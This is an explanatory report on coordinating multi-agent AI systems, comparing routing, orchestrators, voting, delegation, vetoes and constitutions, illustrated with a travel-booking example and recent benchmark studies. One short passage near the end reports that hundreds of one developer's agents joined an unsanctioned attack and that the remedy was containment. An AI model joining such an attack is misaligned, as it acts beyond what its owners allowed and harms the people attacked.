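# When multi-agent AI systems need voting, delegation, vetoes and constitutions, and when routing is enough

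## The mechanisms, and three senses in which one can be needed

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that work on one task or act in one environment. An *agent* is an AI model that takes actions over several steps, usually with tools such as a search engine or a booking site. It acts for a *principal*, the person or organisation it answers to, and a principal who also runs the agent is its *owner*. In a multi-agent system, someone has to settle which agent does what, which answer to use when two differ, and whose instructions prevail when two principals disagree.

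Coordinating agents often takes only a single component that passes each task to a suitable agent. In other systems, designers have borrowed from human institutions and given the agents votes, vetoes or written rules. Much of the theory comes from social choice, the study of how to combine individual decisions into a collective one. *Agent-Mediated Social Choice* (Grandi, 2018) describes two decades in which researchers adapted models from economics and political science to societies of artificial agents. Using votes, vetoes or written rules adds messages, computation and delay. Whether this brings any benefit depends on who owns the agents, what goals they serve and whether anyone can check their answers.

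### One travel request

Suppose a small firm owns and runs three agents that book its employees' trips, and is their only principal. One agent searches for flights, one for hotels, and one plans ground transport. An employee has to be at a client's office in Lisbon at nine on Tuesday morning, and the trip can cost at most €900.

If she only wants to move a hotel booking by one night, a rule or a small trained classifier can send her message to only the hotel agent. This is *routing*, in which each task goes to one agent and there is no joint decision. Planning the whole trip is too much for any one specialist, so the firm adds an *orchestrator*, a central agent that divides the task, assigns the parts and assembles the results. The orchestrator collects fares, room prices and travel times, then chooses among the options.

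The orchestrator receives two plans. The employee can fly at dawn on Tuesday and save a hotel night, or fly on Monday evening and sleep near the office. The orchestrator could let the specialists vote. Any fixed rule that turns several answers or preferences into one decision is a form of *aggregation*, and a *voting rule* is the form that takes ballots and returns a winner or a ranking. The flight agent votes for dawn because the ticket is cheaper, and the hotel agent does the same because the plan saves a room. The ground agent votes for Monday because it has a notice of a metro strike on Tuesday morning. Dawn wins by two to one, and the employee misses her meeting because the ballots contained only the agents' choices, so the orchestrator never received the strike notice.

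Someone also has to choose the question to vote on, and that choice can change the result. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, retells a puzzle from legal theory in which three judges must find for the plaintiff if there was a contract and the defendant breached it. One judge finds a contract but no breach. Another finds no contract, but thinks the conduct would have breached one. The third finds both. Two of the three judges accept each premise, so a vote on the premises favours the plaintiff, but a vote on the verdict favours the defendant by two to one. Similarly, an orchestrator can end up with a different trip if its specialists vote on whether the flight will be on time and whether the metro will run, rather than on the trip itself.

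Under *delegated voting*, also called liquid democracy, a participant may pass its vote to another, who may pass it on. The hotel agent has no data on crossing Lisbon and passes its vote to the flight agent, which has none either and passes both votes to the ground agent. Monday now wins by three votes to none. The agent with the relevant information holds all the votes, but only because the other two picked the right delegate. If the ground agent had passed its vote to the flight agent instead, dawn would have won unanimously. Grandi proposes a different arrangement, in which each citizen has a software agent that votes on her behalf and no vote passes from one voter to another.

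A *veto* is the power of one participant to stop a proposal even if all the others support it. If the ground agent holds one, it can block the dawn flight after losing the vote, but it cannot use the veto to book the Monday flight instead. If all three agents hold vetoes, the employee may end up with no trip. A designer who adds a veto assumes that a missed booking does less harm than a bad one.

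The firm may then write some of this down: a majority chooses between plans, the ground agent may veto, and no agent spends more than €900 without a manager's approval. If it adds that a majority large enough to pick a plan is not enough to change these rules, it has given the agents a *constitution*, a set of rules that bind ordinary decisions and are harder to change than those decisions. Without that addition, two agents could lift the spending cap as soon as it got in their way.

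A *participation mechanism* is a procedure by which people affected by a system help set its rules. So far nobody has asked the employee, who would have to get up at four for the dawn flight, how much sleep she thinks is worth losing to save the price of a hotel room. The firm could poll its staff on the earliest acceptable departure and write the answer into the constitution. This would not make the agents better at finding flights, but they would be searching for a trip that meets the travellers' standard as well as the firm's. Such procedures can fail because too few people take part. Grandi notes that when Madrid held an electronic vote on plans for one of its main squares, 8 per cent of eligible citizens voted.

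### One designer or many

Research on systems of this kind is older than language models, and by the early 1990s it had split into two programmes. In *distributed problem solving*, one designer builds all the agents to solve one overall problem. If the designer can show that a way of acting is good for the whole system, they can program every agent to act that way. The other programme was called *multi-agent systems*, a name that now covers both. It studied agents that had different designers and different goals, where no single body could set all their preferences. A designer in that setting can only shape the rules under which the agents interact, so that each agent, in pursuing its own goal, also acts in a way the others can tolerate.

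*Rules of Encounter* (Rosenschein and Zlotkin, 1994) treats the second problem as one of designing conventions for negotiation among computers. *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) stresses that the environment of interaction matters most when the machines come from independent designers.

The firm's three booking agents belong to the first programme. If the flight agent belonged to an airline and the hotel agent to a hotel chain, they would belong to the second. If the airline's agent votes for the airline's own flight, it has no defect to repair, and the firm could not reprogram it anyway. Who sets an agent's goal matters more here than who trained its model. A firm can buy agents from three vendors and direct them all to serve its own travel budget, while two competing buyers can each run an agent on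 the same model.

### Why one informed decision-maker does at least as well as a vote

Economics provides a general argument against voting in the one-designer case. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set out the underlying theory in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). Radner (2018) defines a team in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* as decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may have different information.

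Let agent *i* observe ω_i, and write ω for all the observations together. Let R(a, s) be the payoff that every agent shares when the team takes action *a* and the world is in state *s*. In a vote, agent *i* turns its observation into a ballot b_i(ω_i), and the voting rule *f* turns the ballots into an action. That action is f(b_1(ω_1), …, b_n(ω_n)), which is itself just a function of ω. A single decision-maker who has all of ω can use any function δ of ω, this one included. Therefore

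max over δ of E[R(δ(ω), s)] ≥ E[R(f(b_1(ω_1), …, b_n(ω_n)), s)].

The left side is the best result the single decision-maker can achieve, and the right side is the result of the vote. The argument holds for any voting rule, including delegated votes and vetoes. The two sides can be equal, for instance when the ballots contain all the relevant information. They differ in the Lisbon case, where a decision-maker that sees the fares, the room price and the strike notice books Monday.

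Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, prove a version for agents that act over many steps. Their agents share one reward, receive messages instantly and without error, and remember everything. If sending messages does not reduce the reward, sending every observation to everyone is at least as good as any other policy. In the proof, a fully communicating team can reconstruct what each member would have believed if some had kept quiet or misreported, and take the same actions, so it cannot do worse. Once everyone has the same information, the team's planning problem becomes that of a single agent with all the observations and actions. Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, had noted the same equivalence for a firm, where complete communication among managers yields the same information as reports to a central board that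 computes every decision and sends it back.

The argument compares the best possible rules, which limits what a designer can conclude from it. An orchestrator built on a language model may miss the strike notice in a long pooled text, in which case three separate answers might well beat its single answer. The inequality limits what voting can add to perfect use of the pooled information, but how close a given model comes to perfect use has to be tested by experiment.

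### Where the argument stops

The argument requires a shared payoff, free communication and someone who can decide. Real systems depart from these conditions in at least six ways.

*Communication uses resources or loses information.* Pynadath and Tambe concede that real domains rarely offer free communication. Without it, and with each agent seeing only part of the world, finding the best joint policy for two or more agents is NEXP-complete, so it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. This difficulty alone doesn't make a vote necessary, because a short message may lose little. Groves and Radner consider an engineer programming computers joined by channels of limited capacity, and model the problem as one manager allocating a scarce resource to many enterprises. If the manager announces a price and the enterprises reply once with their demands, expected output is as high as if they had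 sent the manager every detail of production. The percentage loss relative to complete communication among all parties tends to zero as the number of enterprises grows. The model assumes quadratic production functions, but it gives designers a reason to look for a good summary before using a vote. A ballot is itself a very short summary, and O'Leary (2013), in *Models of Consensus for Multiple Agent Systems*, suggests that voting could efficiently approximate a full decision analysis.

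*There is no verifier.* A *verifier* is a test, program or person that can tell a right answer from a wrong one without too much effort or expense. If one exists, the orchestrator can collect candidate answers and keep one that passes. For example, adding up the prices shows whether a trip costs less than €900. But on Monday, no such check can establish whether the metro will run on Tuesday, so agreement among several agents may be the best evidence available.

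*The agents have different goals.* Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, observes that a team has no incentive problem because its members have no conflict of interest. He then studies a conglomerate whose head allocates resources based on reports from the managers of its units, and shows that a manager may gain by sending false reports. Paying a wage only for correct decisions would prevent this, but the head would already have to know which decisions were correct. Paying each manager a share of total profit requires less knowledge but rewards good and bad managers alike. Groves constructs a third payment scheme, under which accurate reports and the best decisions serve each manager's own interest and the head needs no extra information. For voting and allocation rules, the corresponding ideal is *strategy-proofness*, meaning that no participant gains by misreporting what it wants or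 knows.

*There is no common superior.* The conglomerate has a head who sets everyone's pay, but if the employee's firm and the client share the cost of the trip and disagree about it, an orchestrator run by either side is a party to the dispute, so the two have to agree on a procedure. Arrow's theorem limits what that procedure can achieve, because no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of plausible requirements.

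*Identities are unknown.* A fair count of votes requires being able to tell voters apart. In an open marketplace, a hotel chain could start a hundred copies of its booking agent and have each one vote.

*The people affected are not represented.* The shared payoff in the team argument belongs to the owner. Agents can pool their information perfectly and maximise that payoff in ways that harm travellers, or the neighbours of an apartment block that the hotel agent has filled with short lets.

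### Accuracy, incentives and authority

A system can need a mechanism such as a vote or a veto in three senses. This classification is the report's own and isn't established in the literature. A system needs a mechanism *for accuracy* when no simpler arrangement is right as often, *for incentives* when self-interested agents would otherwise spoil the result, and *for authority* when nobody has the right to decide alone.

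The three claims need different evidence. Researchers can test the first by comparing the mechanism with a single agent or a router at the same cost and counting the right answers. The second depends on whether an agent can gain by reporting falsely or acting selfishly, and on how much damage follows. The third depends on who owns what, who has consented, and who bears the consequences, so experiments on answer quality can't settle it.

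Slavkovik comes close to part of this by separating the kinds of question a group of agents may face. Some have a true answer, such as the weight of an ox. For these, the group should pick the judgment most likely to be true, and it may give better judges more weight. Others are matters of preference. Each participant is the authority on its own preferences and should count as much as any other. A third kind can be settled by only one agent. For example, if only the hotel agent can hold a room until six, the other agents have nothing useful to say about whether it can. A list made up entirely of such questions requires no collective decision. Her classification does not cover incentives.

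A mechanism can be needed in one sense but not in another. Suppose the firm runs nine copies of an agent and lets them vote on whether the metro will run. The copies have nothing to gain from a false answer, and the firm may decide as it likes, so only accuracy could justify the vote. Whether voting improves accuracy depends on how often each copy is right. O'Leary applies Condorcet's jury theorem to independent agents and finds that when nine agents are each right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. When each is right 30 per cent of the time, the majority is right only about 10 per cent of the time, so the firm would do better to ask a single agent.

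Groves's payments help with incentives and little else. They don't help a team whose members already share a goal, and they assume a head whose right to allocate resources is undisputed. The firm and client who share the cost of the Lisbon trip have no such head. Even if an orchestrator owned by the firm chose better trips than any procedure the two could agree on, the client could still refuse to pay for a decision it had no part in.

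The senses can also conflict. If the ground agent has the best record of predicting strikes, giving its vote more weight improves the forecast. But when the firm polls its employees on how early they are willing to fly, giving more weight to those who know most about flight schedules would defeat the purpose of the poll, which is to learn what employees prefer.

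## One owner and divisible work: the Google and MIT comparison of agent architectures

The travel firm owns its three booking agents and sets their goals, so it doesn't need a vote or a veto to reconcile their incentives or settle who has authority. It may still want one to improve accuracy, but it should first find out whether it needs several agents, since one agent with every tool could plan the whole Lisbon trip. Researchers at Google and MIT compared single agents with four kinds of team, in 260 combinations of model, task and design. Compared with a single agent, the best team nearly doubled the success rate on financial analysis, and the worst cut it by more than two-thirds on a planning task.

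### How a router chooses a model

A router is the simplest way to use more than one model. Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouter*, describe the many existing designs in common terms. When a query arrives, the router converts it into a form it can compare with earlier queries, often a list of numbers that places similar queries close together. It also holds a description of each candidate model, such as its size and price or its record on past queries. A scoring function then estimates how well each model would handle the query, and a decision rule picks one. For a query *q*, the router looks for the model *m* with the highest value of

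expected quality(m, q) − λ · cost(m),

where λ, which is zero or more, sets how much quality the owner will give up to save money. Suppose a small model completes 80 per cent of hotel changes at one cent each, and a large model completes 90 per cent at five cents. With costs in euros and λ = 1, the small model scores 0.79 and the large one 0.85, so the large model gets the request. With λ = 5 the scores are 0.75 and 0.65, and the small model gets it.

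To get the estimates, Feng and colleagues send every training query to every candidate model, score the answers, record what each one cost, and fit the router to the results. A nearest-neighbour router needs no fitting because it looks up the most similar past queries and picks a model that solved them. A cascade starts with a cheap model and calls an expensive one only if the first answer fails a check.

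Feng and colleagues tested these routers on 18 open-weight models with 7 billion to 671 billion parameters. Always using the largest model cost the most and gave mediocre results, since smaller models could answer many of the questions it got wrong. On a mixture of knowledge, mathematics and programming questions, the largest model scored 70.29 and the best router scored 80.56. That router fell to tenth out of eleven when cost counted most heavily, so an owner has to set λ before choosing a router.

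A router can also choose the model for each agent inside a multi-agent system. Feng and colleagues built five such systems, including a hub with subordinate agents, a chain, and a planner followed by an executor and a summariser, and routed each agent's prompt separately. The best router averaged 76.48 across the five systems, compared with 71.48 when every agent used the largest model. Six of the seven learned routers scored higher than that baseline.

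This result supports routing more than it supports using several agents. The largest model scored 70.29 when it answered the same kinds of question alone, so putting it into a team added little more than a point. The best router for whole questions scored 80.56, higher than any router's average inside the teams. The comparison is rough because the two sets of runs served different purposes, but it gives an owner little reason to divide a question that one well-chosen model can answer.

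### What an orchestrator adds

Unlike a simple router, which only chooses a model, an orchestrator stays in charge until the task is finished. It reads the specialists' reports and can ask for more work before writing the final answer. In the Google and MIT comparison, an orchestrator directed three subordinate agents for up to five rounds, and each could take three steps per round.

Each instruction and report uses *tokens*, the word fragments that language models read and write and that providers charge for. Developers who run multi-agent systems report large gains, but with many times the token use of a single agent. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) cites Anthropic's 2025 account as an example, and notes that studies that hold computation fixed often find a single agent does as well or better.

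A fair test therefore has to give a single agent and a group of agents the same total budget. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) compares scaling up, which spends the whole budget on one agent, with scaling out, which divides it among many. In its model, the better choice depends heavily on how quickly one agent improves with more computation. If it improves quickly, giving tokens to other agents means giving up a large improvement in that one.

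The firm could also keep the specialisms but drop the separate agents. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) examines a single agent that picks from a library of skills. It came close to multi-agent performance with far fewer tokens and less delay. The agent began to choose badly once the library passed a certain size, mainly because some skills were too similar. Hierarchical routing, such as choosing a group of skills and then a skill within it, eased the problem. A booking agent with three skills, for flights, hotels and ground transport, should be well below that limit.

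### Five designs on six kinds of task

The Google and MIT researchers gave the single agent and the four teams the same tools. In the *independent* team, three agents worked separately, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. The *centralised* team had an orchestrator. In the *decentralised* team, three agents debated for three rounds to reach a consensus. The *hybrid* team had an orchestrator, and the agents under it could also message one another.

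The researchers ran all five designs on six *benchmarks*, standard sets of tasks with a scoring method. They tested nine models on four of the benchmarks and eight on the other two, all from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the table below, the bracketed figures show changes relative to the single agent's success rate, so +80.8% means a rise from 34.9 per cent to 63.1 per cent of tasks.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Single agent | Best team | Weakest team |
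|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, 63.1% (+80.8%) | Independent (+57%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Research across websites | 31.8% | Decentralised, 34.7% (+9.2%) | Independent (−35%) |
| WorkBench | Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | Decentralised, 66.4% (+5.6%) | Independent (−11%) |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% (+1.7%) | Centralised, 27.8% (−19.2%) |
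| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% (−2.1%) | Independent, 44.4% (−14.9%) |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% (−39.1%) | Independent, 17.0% (−70.0%) |

Using a team reduced performance by an average of 0.3 per cent across all the benchmarks and team designs. That average is of almost no use for predicting the effect on a particular task, because the results vary so widely between rows.

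The records of individual runs suggest why finance and Minecraft differ. To analyse a company, one agent can read regulatory news while another reads the company's filings and a third examines its operations. None of them needs the others' results, and the orchestrator combines their reports at the end. A single agent worked through the same sources in turn and covered less. To craft a diorite wall in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks of diorite into a grid and crafts the wall. The centralised team used three agents for this, but only the one that crafted the wall had a necessary job. One of the others researched the recipe, and the other checked an inventory that every agent could already see.

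The researchers concluded that how well teams do depends on whether a task divides into parallel parts, and the two examples fit that well. They also gave each benchmark a complexity score, but it adds little support. Finance Agent and PlanCraft had almost the same score (0.407 and 0.419), although teams did very well on the first and very badly on the second. The score was also partly based on how much teams had lost on each benchmark, so it can't independently predict those losses.

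In a small trial on BrowseComp-Plus, centralised teams that gave different models fixed roles scored on average 12.6 percentage points below teams made up only of the stronger model. This is compatible with Feng and colleagues' findings, because their routers picked a model for each prompt, whereas a weak model in this trial kept its role whatever the prompt required.

### Where teams lose accuracy

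An agent that delegates has to put what it knows into a message, which can leave something out. Yang and Shi built a customer-service team in which an orchestrator wrote orders for a database agent but never saw the definitions of the database tools. The database agent carried out only about a quarter of the orders exactly as written, and thirteen per cent of the orders named a tool that did not exist. A single agent that can see its own tools does not have to describe them.

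Coordination also uses up tokens that an agent could have spent on the task. The Google and MIT researchers matched the designs at a mean of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, which leaves roughly 670 tokens for each turn. The centralised team took 27.7 turns, which leaves about 170. From the average number of turns in each design, the researchers fitted the curve

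turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724,

where *n* is the number of agents. The curve predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten, although that is a long way beyond the small teams that supplied the data.

Token use may have been only loosely matched. The centralised team had almost the same overall success rate as the single agent but only about a third as many successes per token, which implies it used about three times as many tokens. Yang and Shi also point out that the comparison matched average token use, with no stated limit on each run. If the teams did use more tokens, their results look better than they would have under a strict limit.

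The team size at which these costs outweigh the benefits varies. The researchers warned that reasoning becomes too thin beyond three or four agents on a fixed budget, yet in a separate trial one of the weaker models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven. For web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents and rose in larger teams. However, a team that uses few tokens per agent can still build a worse website than a single agent would.

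Errors also spread. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how an invented fact or a wrong tool call can pass through successive rounds until its source is hard to find. If the hotel agent misreads a date, the ground agent may book a car for the wrong morning, and the itinerary will still look consistent. The independent team in the Google and MIT comparison had no step at which anyone could notice such a mistake.

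### A central check is not a vote

To measure how errors spread, the researchers analysed the tokens in the record, or *trace*, of each run. They estimated that errors grew to 17.2 times the single-agent level in independent teams, 7.8 times in decentralised teams, 5.1 times in hybrid teams and 4.4 times in centralised teams.

The factor of 17.2 describes errors within a run, and many of those errors evidently never changed the final result. Independent teams failed on 63.0 per cent of tasks and single agents on 53.4 per cent, so independent teams failed 1.18 times as often. Centralised teams failed on 53.7 per cent. Once the researchers had controlled for the other measures of coordination, the estimates of error growth did not significantly predict success on their own. They did so only in combination with the single agent's success rate. When that rate was higher, error growth predicted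 a greater reduction in a team's success.

Still, checking reduced certain mistakes. Single agents contradicted themselves at rates between 12.3 and 18.7 per cent, compared with 9.1 per cent for centralised teams and 16.8 per cent for independent teams. Single agents failed to use earlier information at rates between 15.8 and 25.2 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent for teams with an orchestrator. Across the three designs in which agents exchanged messages, factual errors fell by 22.7 per cent on average. The reduction was largest in finance, where structured figures are easy to compare.

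The orchestrator achieved this by reading the reports and comparing their reasoning before it wrote an answer, rather than counting how many subordinates supported each option. In the Lisbon case, comparing the reports this way would have revealed the strike notice that the ballots left out.

Decentralised teams, whose agents criticised one another, succeeded on 47.7 per cent of tasks overall, slightly more than centralised teams at 46.3 per cent, so the check may not have to be central. In one set of runs the decentralised teams voted after the debate, so the results can't separate the effect of the vote from that of the criticism. The independent agents never voted, so the comparison didn't test a plain majority vote. In finance, independent teams improved on the single agent by 57 per cent without a check, so most of the gain there came from dividing the work. Having someone read the results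 improved performance further.

### How far to trust the 45 per cent rule

The best-known result of the comparison is a rule of thumb: adding agents stops paying once a single agent succeeds on about 45 per cent of tasks. The rule comes from a regression, an equation fitted to the success rates of all 260 combinations. Let *a* stand for the number of agents and *b* for the single agent's success rate, both on standardised scales. The part of the equation that involves *a* is

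0.040a − 0.236ab.

More agents raise predicted performance only while 0.236*b* is less than 0.040, which means *b* must be below 0.17. The researchers convert this to a success rate of about 45 per cent. A capable agent leaves fewer failures for a team to correct, but the team still uses compute to exchange messages.

The threshold is much less certain than a single number makes it appear. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the data are compatible with no effect. The 0.236 has a p-value of 0.004, but this rises to 0.105 when the test allows for similarity among results from the same benchmark. The single agent's success rate on its own remains statistically significant under this stricter test, but that shows only that teams tend to do better on tasks where single agents also do better, not that gains disappear above a threshold.

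The full equation explains a modest share of the variation in results it was not fitted to, about 37 per cent (cross-validated R² = 0.373). An equation with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so all the measures of coordination together add very little. The full equation is better at ranking designs than at predicting scores, and the researchers report that it picked the best design for 87 per cent of held-out combinations on familiar benchmarks.

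The researchers also checked the rule on 16 pairs of a model and a benchmark, and for 15 of them it correctly predicted whether a team would help. Yang and Shi note that each pair had only 20 tasks, so a success rate could easily be off by 20 points. The check also used the best of the four teams for each pair, which favours the teams because the highest of four noisy scores is likely to be inflated by luck.

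Yang and Shi prove a further difficulty with any such check. Suppose a single agent has a lucky run. Its measured success rate goes up, and the apparent gain from a team goes down by the same amount. The two will then move in opposite directions even if teams help equally at every level of ability. Let β be the true slope of the gain against ability, and *r* the share of the variation in measured scores that reflects real ability. The slope that a regression finds then tends towards

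rβ − (1 − r).

If ability makes no difference (β = 0) and *r* is 0.8, the regression will still give a slope of −0.2. With 20 tasks per pair, a spurious slope like this could easily appear.

Newer models have also surpassed the nine in the main comparison. The researchers tried three later ones on BrowseComp-Plus. The equation picked the hybrid team as the best design for all three, but a centralised or decentralised team did better each time. Teams still helped. Gemini 3.0 Pro's success rate rose from 36 per cent alone to 50 per cent in its best team, and GPT-5.2's rose from 45 to 48 per cent. An owner applying the rule should therefore measure its current model on its own tasks rather than rely on published success rates.

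### A test with customers

All six benchmarks gave the agent a task and let it work without further input from a person. Yang and Shi tested the rule in customer service, where a person supplies information bit by bit and sometimes asks for things that company policy forbids. They registered their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 conversations on airline bookings, retail orders and telephone faults, with a language model playing the customer.

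Their team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer and kept records of the task and its progress. A database agent made all the tool calls, and a policy adviser answered questions but could not block an order. Yang and Shi gave the team a generous limit in each conversation, four times the level that three-quarters of the single agent's conversations had stayed within.

The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 model-subject pairs that met Yang and Shi's basic technical checks, and tied in the 13th. The average loss was 28 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 12 to 44. The rule predicts that a team should help when the single agent scores below 45 per cent, but in the two pairs where the single agent was clearly below that level, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. Without the ceiling, the team matched the single agent in one of those two pairs, using 5.5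 times the single agent's typical number of tokens, and still lost by 10 points in the other. The only clear gain was 10 points, in the tied pair, when Yang and Shi changed the model that played the customer.

Most of the loss came from conversations in which the team ran out of tokens. Gemini 3 Flash solved 91.3 per cent of the telephone problems when it worked alone but only 10.7 per cent as a team, which ran out of tokens in 68 per cent of those conversations. Wrongful changes to the database, which the extra agents should have prevented, fell only from 55 to 43 in 1,950 conversations, a difference that could be chance. Cases in which the system failed to make any required change rose from 126 to 268.

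The missing tool definitions make this a weaker test of orchestration in general. Yang and Shi found the fault after seeing the results. In a small trial, a correction raised the share of orders carried out as written from about 25 to 72 per cent, but they did not repeat the full experiment. A better-built team might lose by less, or even win. The experiment does show that a low single-agent score does not by itself justify a team, and that a team can fail through a design mistake that a single agent would have no occasion to make. For agents of this kind that serve people, Yang and Shi recommend a single agent as the default until a team proves better in the same setting with the same computation.

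For the travel firm, the sensible order is to route simple requests, then try a single agent on whole trips, then add an orchestrator if searches for flights, hotels and transport can run separately and the trips improve enough to justify the added cost. Neither the gains in finance nor the losses in Minecraft depended on giving agents formal voting or veto rights.

### When one owner does not mean one goal

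This advice assumes that agents with one owner pursue that owner's goal. But METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of one developer's agents had joined an unsanctioned attack. The remedy in such a case is containment, or restricting what the agents can reach and being able to stop them. A vote among those agents would have given the attackers hundreds of votes.

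## Many answers to one question: voting among language models

On Monday afternoon the travel firm has to guess whether the Lisbon metro will run the next morning. A union has announced a strike, but talks continue, so the firm can't look up the answer. It can ask one agent to read the news and answer yes or no, or it can ask five agents and take the most common answer. Since the firm owns all five, only better accuracy could justify the vote.

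The most successful teams in the Google and MIT comparison split a task into parts, whereas with voting every agent answers the same question in full. The agents may run on different models, but developers often run a single model several times. The model picks its words partly at random, so each run, or *sample*, can end in a different answer. Developers can then take the most frequent answer, a method researchers call *self-consistency*.

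### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 worked out how often the majority of a jury would be right. Suppose an odd number *n* of voters choose between two answers, one of them right. Each voter is right with probability *p*, and one voter's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. The majority is then right with probability

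P(n, p) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* voters are right. Take five voters who are each right 70 per cent of the time. Exactly three of them are right with probability 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or 30.9 per cent. Exactly four are right 36.0 per cent of the time, and all five 16.8 per cent. The majority is therefore right 83.7 per cent of the time.

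If five voters are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right 68.3 per cent of the time. If each is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority's accuracy falls to 31.7 per cent. As the number of voters grows, the majority's accuracy tends to 100 per cent when each voter's accuracy is above one half and to zero when it is below.

With more than two possible answers, an answer can win without a majority if it gets more votes than any other. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove that such a vote becomes almost certain to pick the right answer as voters are added, provided that each voter is more likely to give the right answer than any other. This holds even if each voter is right well under half the time. Their guarantee requires more than K/Δ² voters, where K is the number of possible answers and Δ is the right answer's lead over the next most likely one. With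 four answers and a lead of ten percentage points, that means more than 400 voters. They also prove a bound for any number of voters who are each right more than half the time, but for five voters who are each right 70 per cent of the time, it guarantees only a 33 per cent chance that the vote is right. Condorcet's formula gives the exact chance, 83.7 per cent, so it is more useful to a designer with only a few agents.

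### Errors that agents share

The formula assumes independent errors. Suppose instead that half of the time all five agents rely on the same news report and give the same answer, which is right 70 per cent of the time, and that otherwise they answer independently. The majority is then right 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 83.7 = 76.8 per cent of the time, so voting improves accuracy by half as much as before. Even an unlimited number of such agents could not exceed 85 per cent, because in half of the cases they would all still give the same answer.

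Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, give a formula for the number of independent voters that a correlated group is worth. If every pair of *N* numerical estimates has correlation ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. In the news-report example ρ is 0.5, so five agents are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of agents is worth more than two. A vote is not an average of numbers, so this is only a rough guide.

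Repeated samples from one model are independent in a narrow sense, because no sample affects another. But the model's chance of being right varies from question to question. Suppose it is right 90 per cent of the time on two-thirds of the questions and 30 per cent of the time on the rest, or 70 per cent overall. Taking a majority vote of five samples raises accuracy on the easier questions to 99.1 per cent and lowers it on the harder ones to 16.3 per cent. Overall accuracy rises to 71.5 per cent, a gain of 1.5 points, whereas Condorcet's formula with *p* = 0.7 would predict a gain of 13.7 points.

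Results from recent models suggest that this kind of overlap is large. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, audited discussions of 4,181 olympiad-style mathematics problems among three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. When the system had to choose among the copies' answers, a usable answer picked at random was right 49.0 per cent of the time. Three independent agents with that accuracy would produce at least one right answer about 87 per cent of the time. The copies did so only 54.9 per cent of the time, and their majority vote was right 49.6 per cent of the time. This is a harsh test of voting because the copies read the same transcript and ran at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness.

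Models from different companies appear to share fewer errors, but they still share some. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,754 questions from six benchmarks. The models debated for two rounds and then voted. The majority was right on 74.3 per cent of the questions, a lone dissenter was right on another 10.0 per cent, and neither was right on the remaining 15.7 per cent. Assuming the models were unanimous whenever they did not split two to one, their individual answers were right about 68 per cent of the time. Three independent models with that accuracy would all be wrong on only about 3 per cent of questions.

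He and colleagues attribute such overlap to similar training data, although they do not directly measure the correlation between the models. The overlap could also come from questions that are hard for every model, or from the debate bringing the answers closer together. Whatever the cause, a vote cannot correct an error that most of the voters make.

Mixing models can still help. *EMS* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models from seven companies with nine samples from one model on five benchmarks. A majority vote among the nine models was right on 87.0 per cent of questions on average, against 85.8 per cent for the nine samples and 84.8 per cent for a single answer from the best model.

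### What debate adds to a vote

Agents may be able to correct one another's mistakes. In *multi-agent debate*, each agent answers a question, reads the others' answers and revises its own, usually for two or more rounds. A vote then picks the final answer. Many systems that use debate do better than a single agent, but we can't tell from that comparison whether the improvement comes from the debate or the vote.

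Choi and colleagues separated the effect of voting from that of debate. They ran five copies of a model on each question and compared the majority vote before any debate with the vote after two, three or five rounds. In one version of the debate, every agent read every other agent's answer. In a sparse version, each agent read only some of them, and in a centralised version, one agent combined the answers in each round. The tests covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, two kinds of common-sense question, and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies. The table gives the average accuracy over all seven.

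| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Five agents, majority vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Five agents, best of nine forms of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Five agents, worst of nine forms of debate | 65.5% | 56.7% |

Debate lost on both models, even though choosing its best form after seeing the results gave it an advantage. The centralised version did worst, scoring below a single agent on average. An orchestrator had raised accuracy in financial analysis by combining reports on different subjects, but here the five agents had no separate parts of the work to combine.

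The averages overstate the vote's advantage over debate for Qwen, because most of it comes from 100 arithmetic problems. The vote scored 99 per cent on those, against 76 per cent after two rounds of full debate. Over the other six tests, the vote averaged 73.2 per cent and the debate 73.4. For Llama, the vote was still about two points ahead of the best debate when the arithmetic was excluded. These results suggest that debate did not reliably improve on the vote and sometimes lowered accuracy.

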